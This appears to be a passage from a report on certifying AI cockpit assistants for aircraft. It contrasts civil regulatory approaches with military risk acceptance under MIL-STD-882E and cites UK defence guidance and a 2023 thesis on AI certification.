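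An applicant could combine all three, using the standard for the training and the code, limits for the dangers that instruments can measure, and a safety case to explain why the evidence is enough. The intent model would depend mostly on the safety case, because the labels may not match what pilots want, and neither a development process nor a monitor can show whether they do.

### Military approval

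Armed forces mostly approve their own aircraft and can weigh the risk of flying against the risk of failing the mission, whereas a civil regulator approves other people's aircraft against fixed limits. In the US Defense Department's system safety process, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and the rating determines who may accept the remaining risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one goes to the senior acquisition official of the service. The department's standard, MIL-STD-882E, also bases the rigour of software work on the severity of a failure and how much control the software has, much as EASA combines assurance levels with AI levels.

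Suppose the assistant causes two crashes per 100,000 flight hours but cuts the helicopter's losses to hostile fire from 20 to 10 over the same hours. Total losses in combat fall from 20 to 12. A commander could reasonably accept that, although a civil regulator would reject the crash rate. In peacetime training there is no hostile fire, so the assistant only adds two crashes per 100,000 hours. Its approval should therefore depend on where the helicopter is flying.

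The weakness of this flexibility is that the organisation judging the risk also wants the aircraft. After the Nimrod review, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently of the people who run it.

Military rules for AI are less developed than the civil drafts, as Capdevila Llompart's thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, found in 2023. The thesis applies EASA's objectives to a camera system that guides a tanker's refuelling boom, and proposes a NATO agreement to fill the gaps. UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) has since set safety, quality and assurance requirements for AI across the British armed forces. These requirements aren't specific to aircraft, so a team building a cockpit assistant would still have to work out what counts as enough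 evidence for one.
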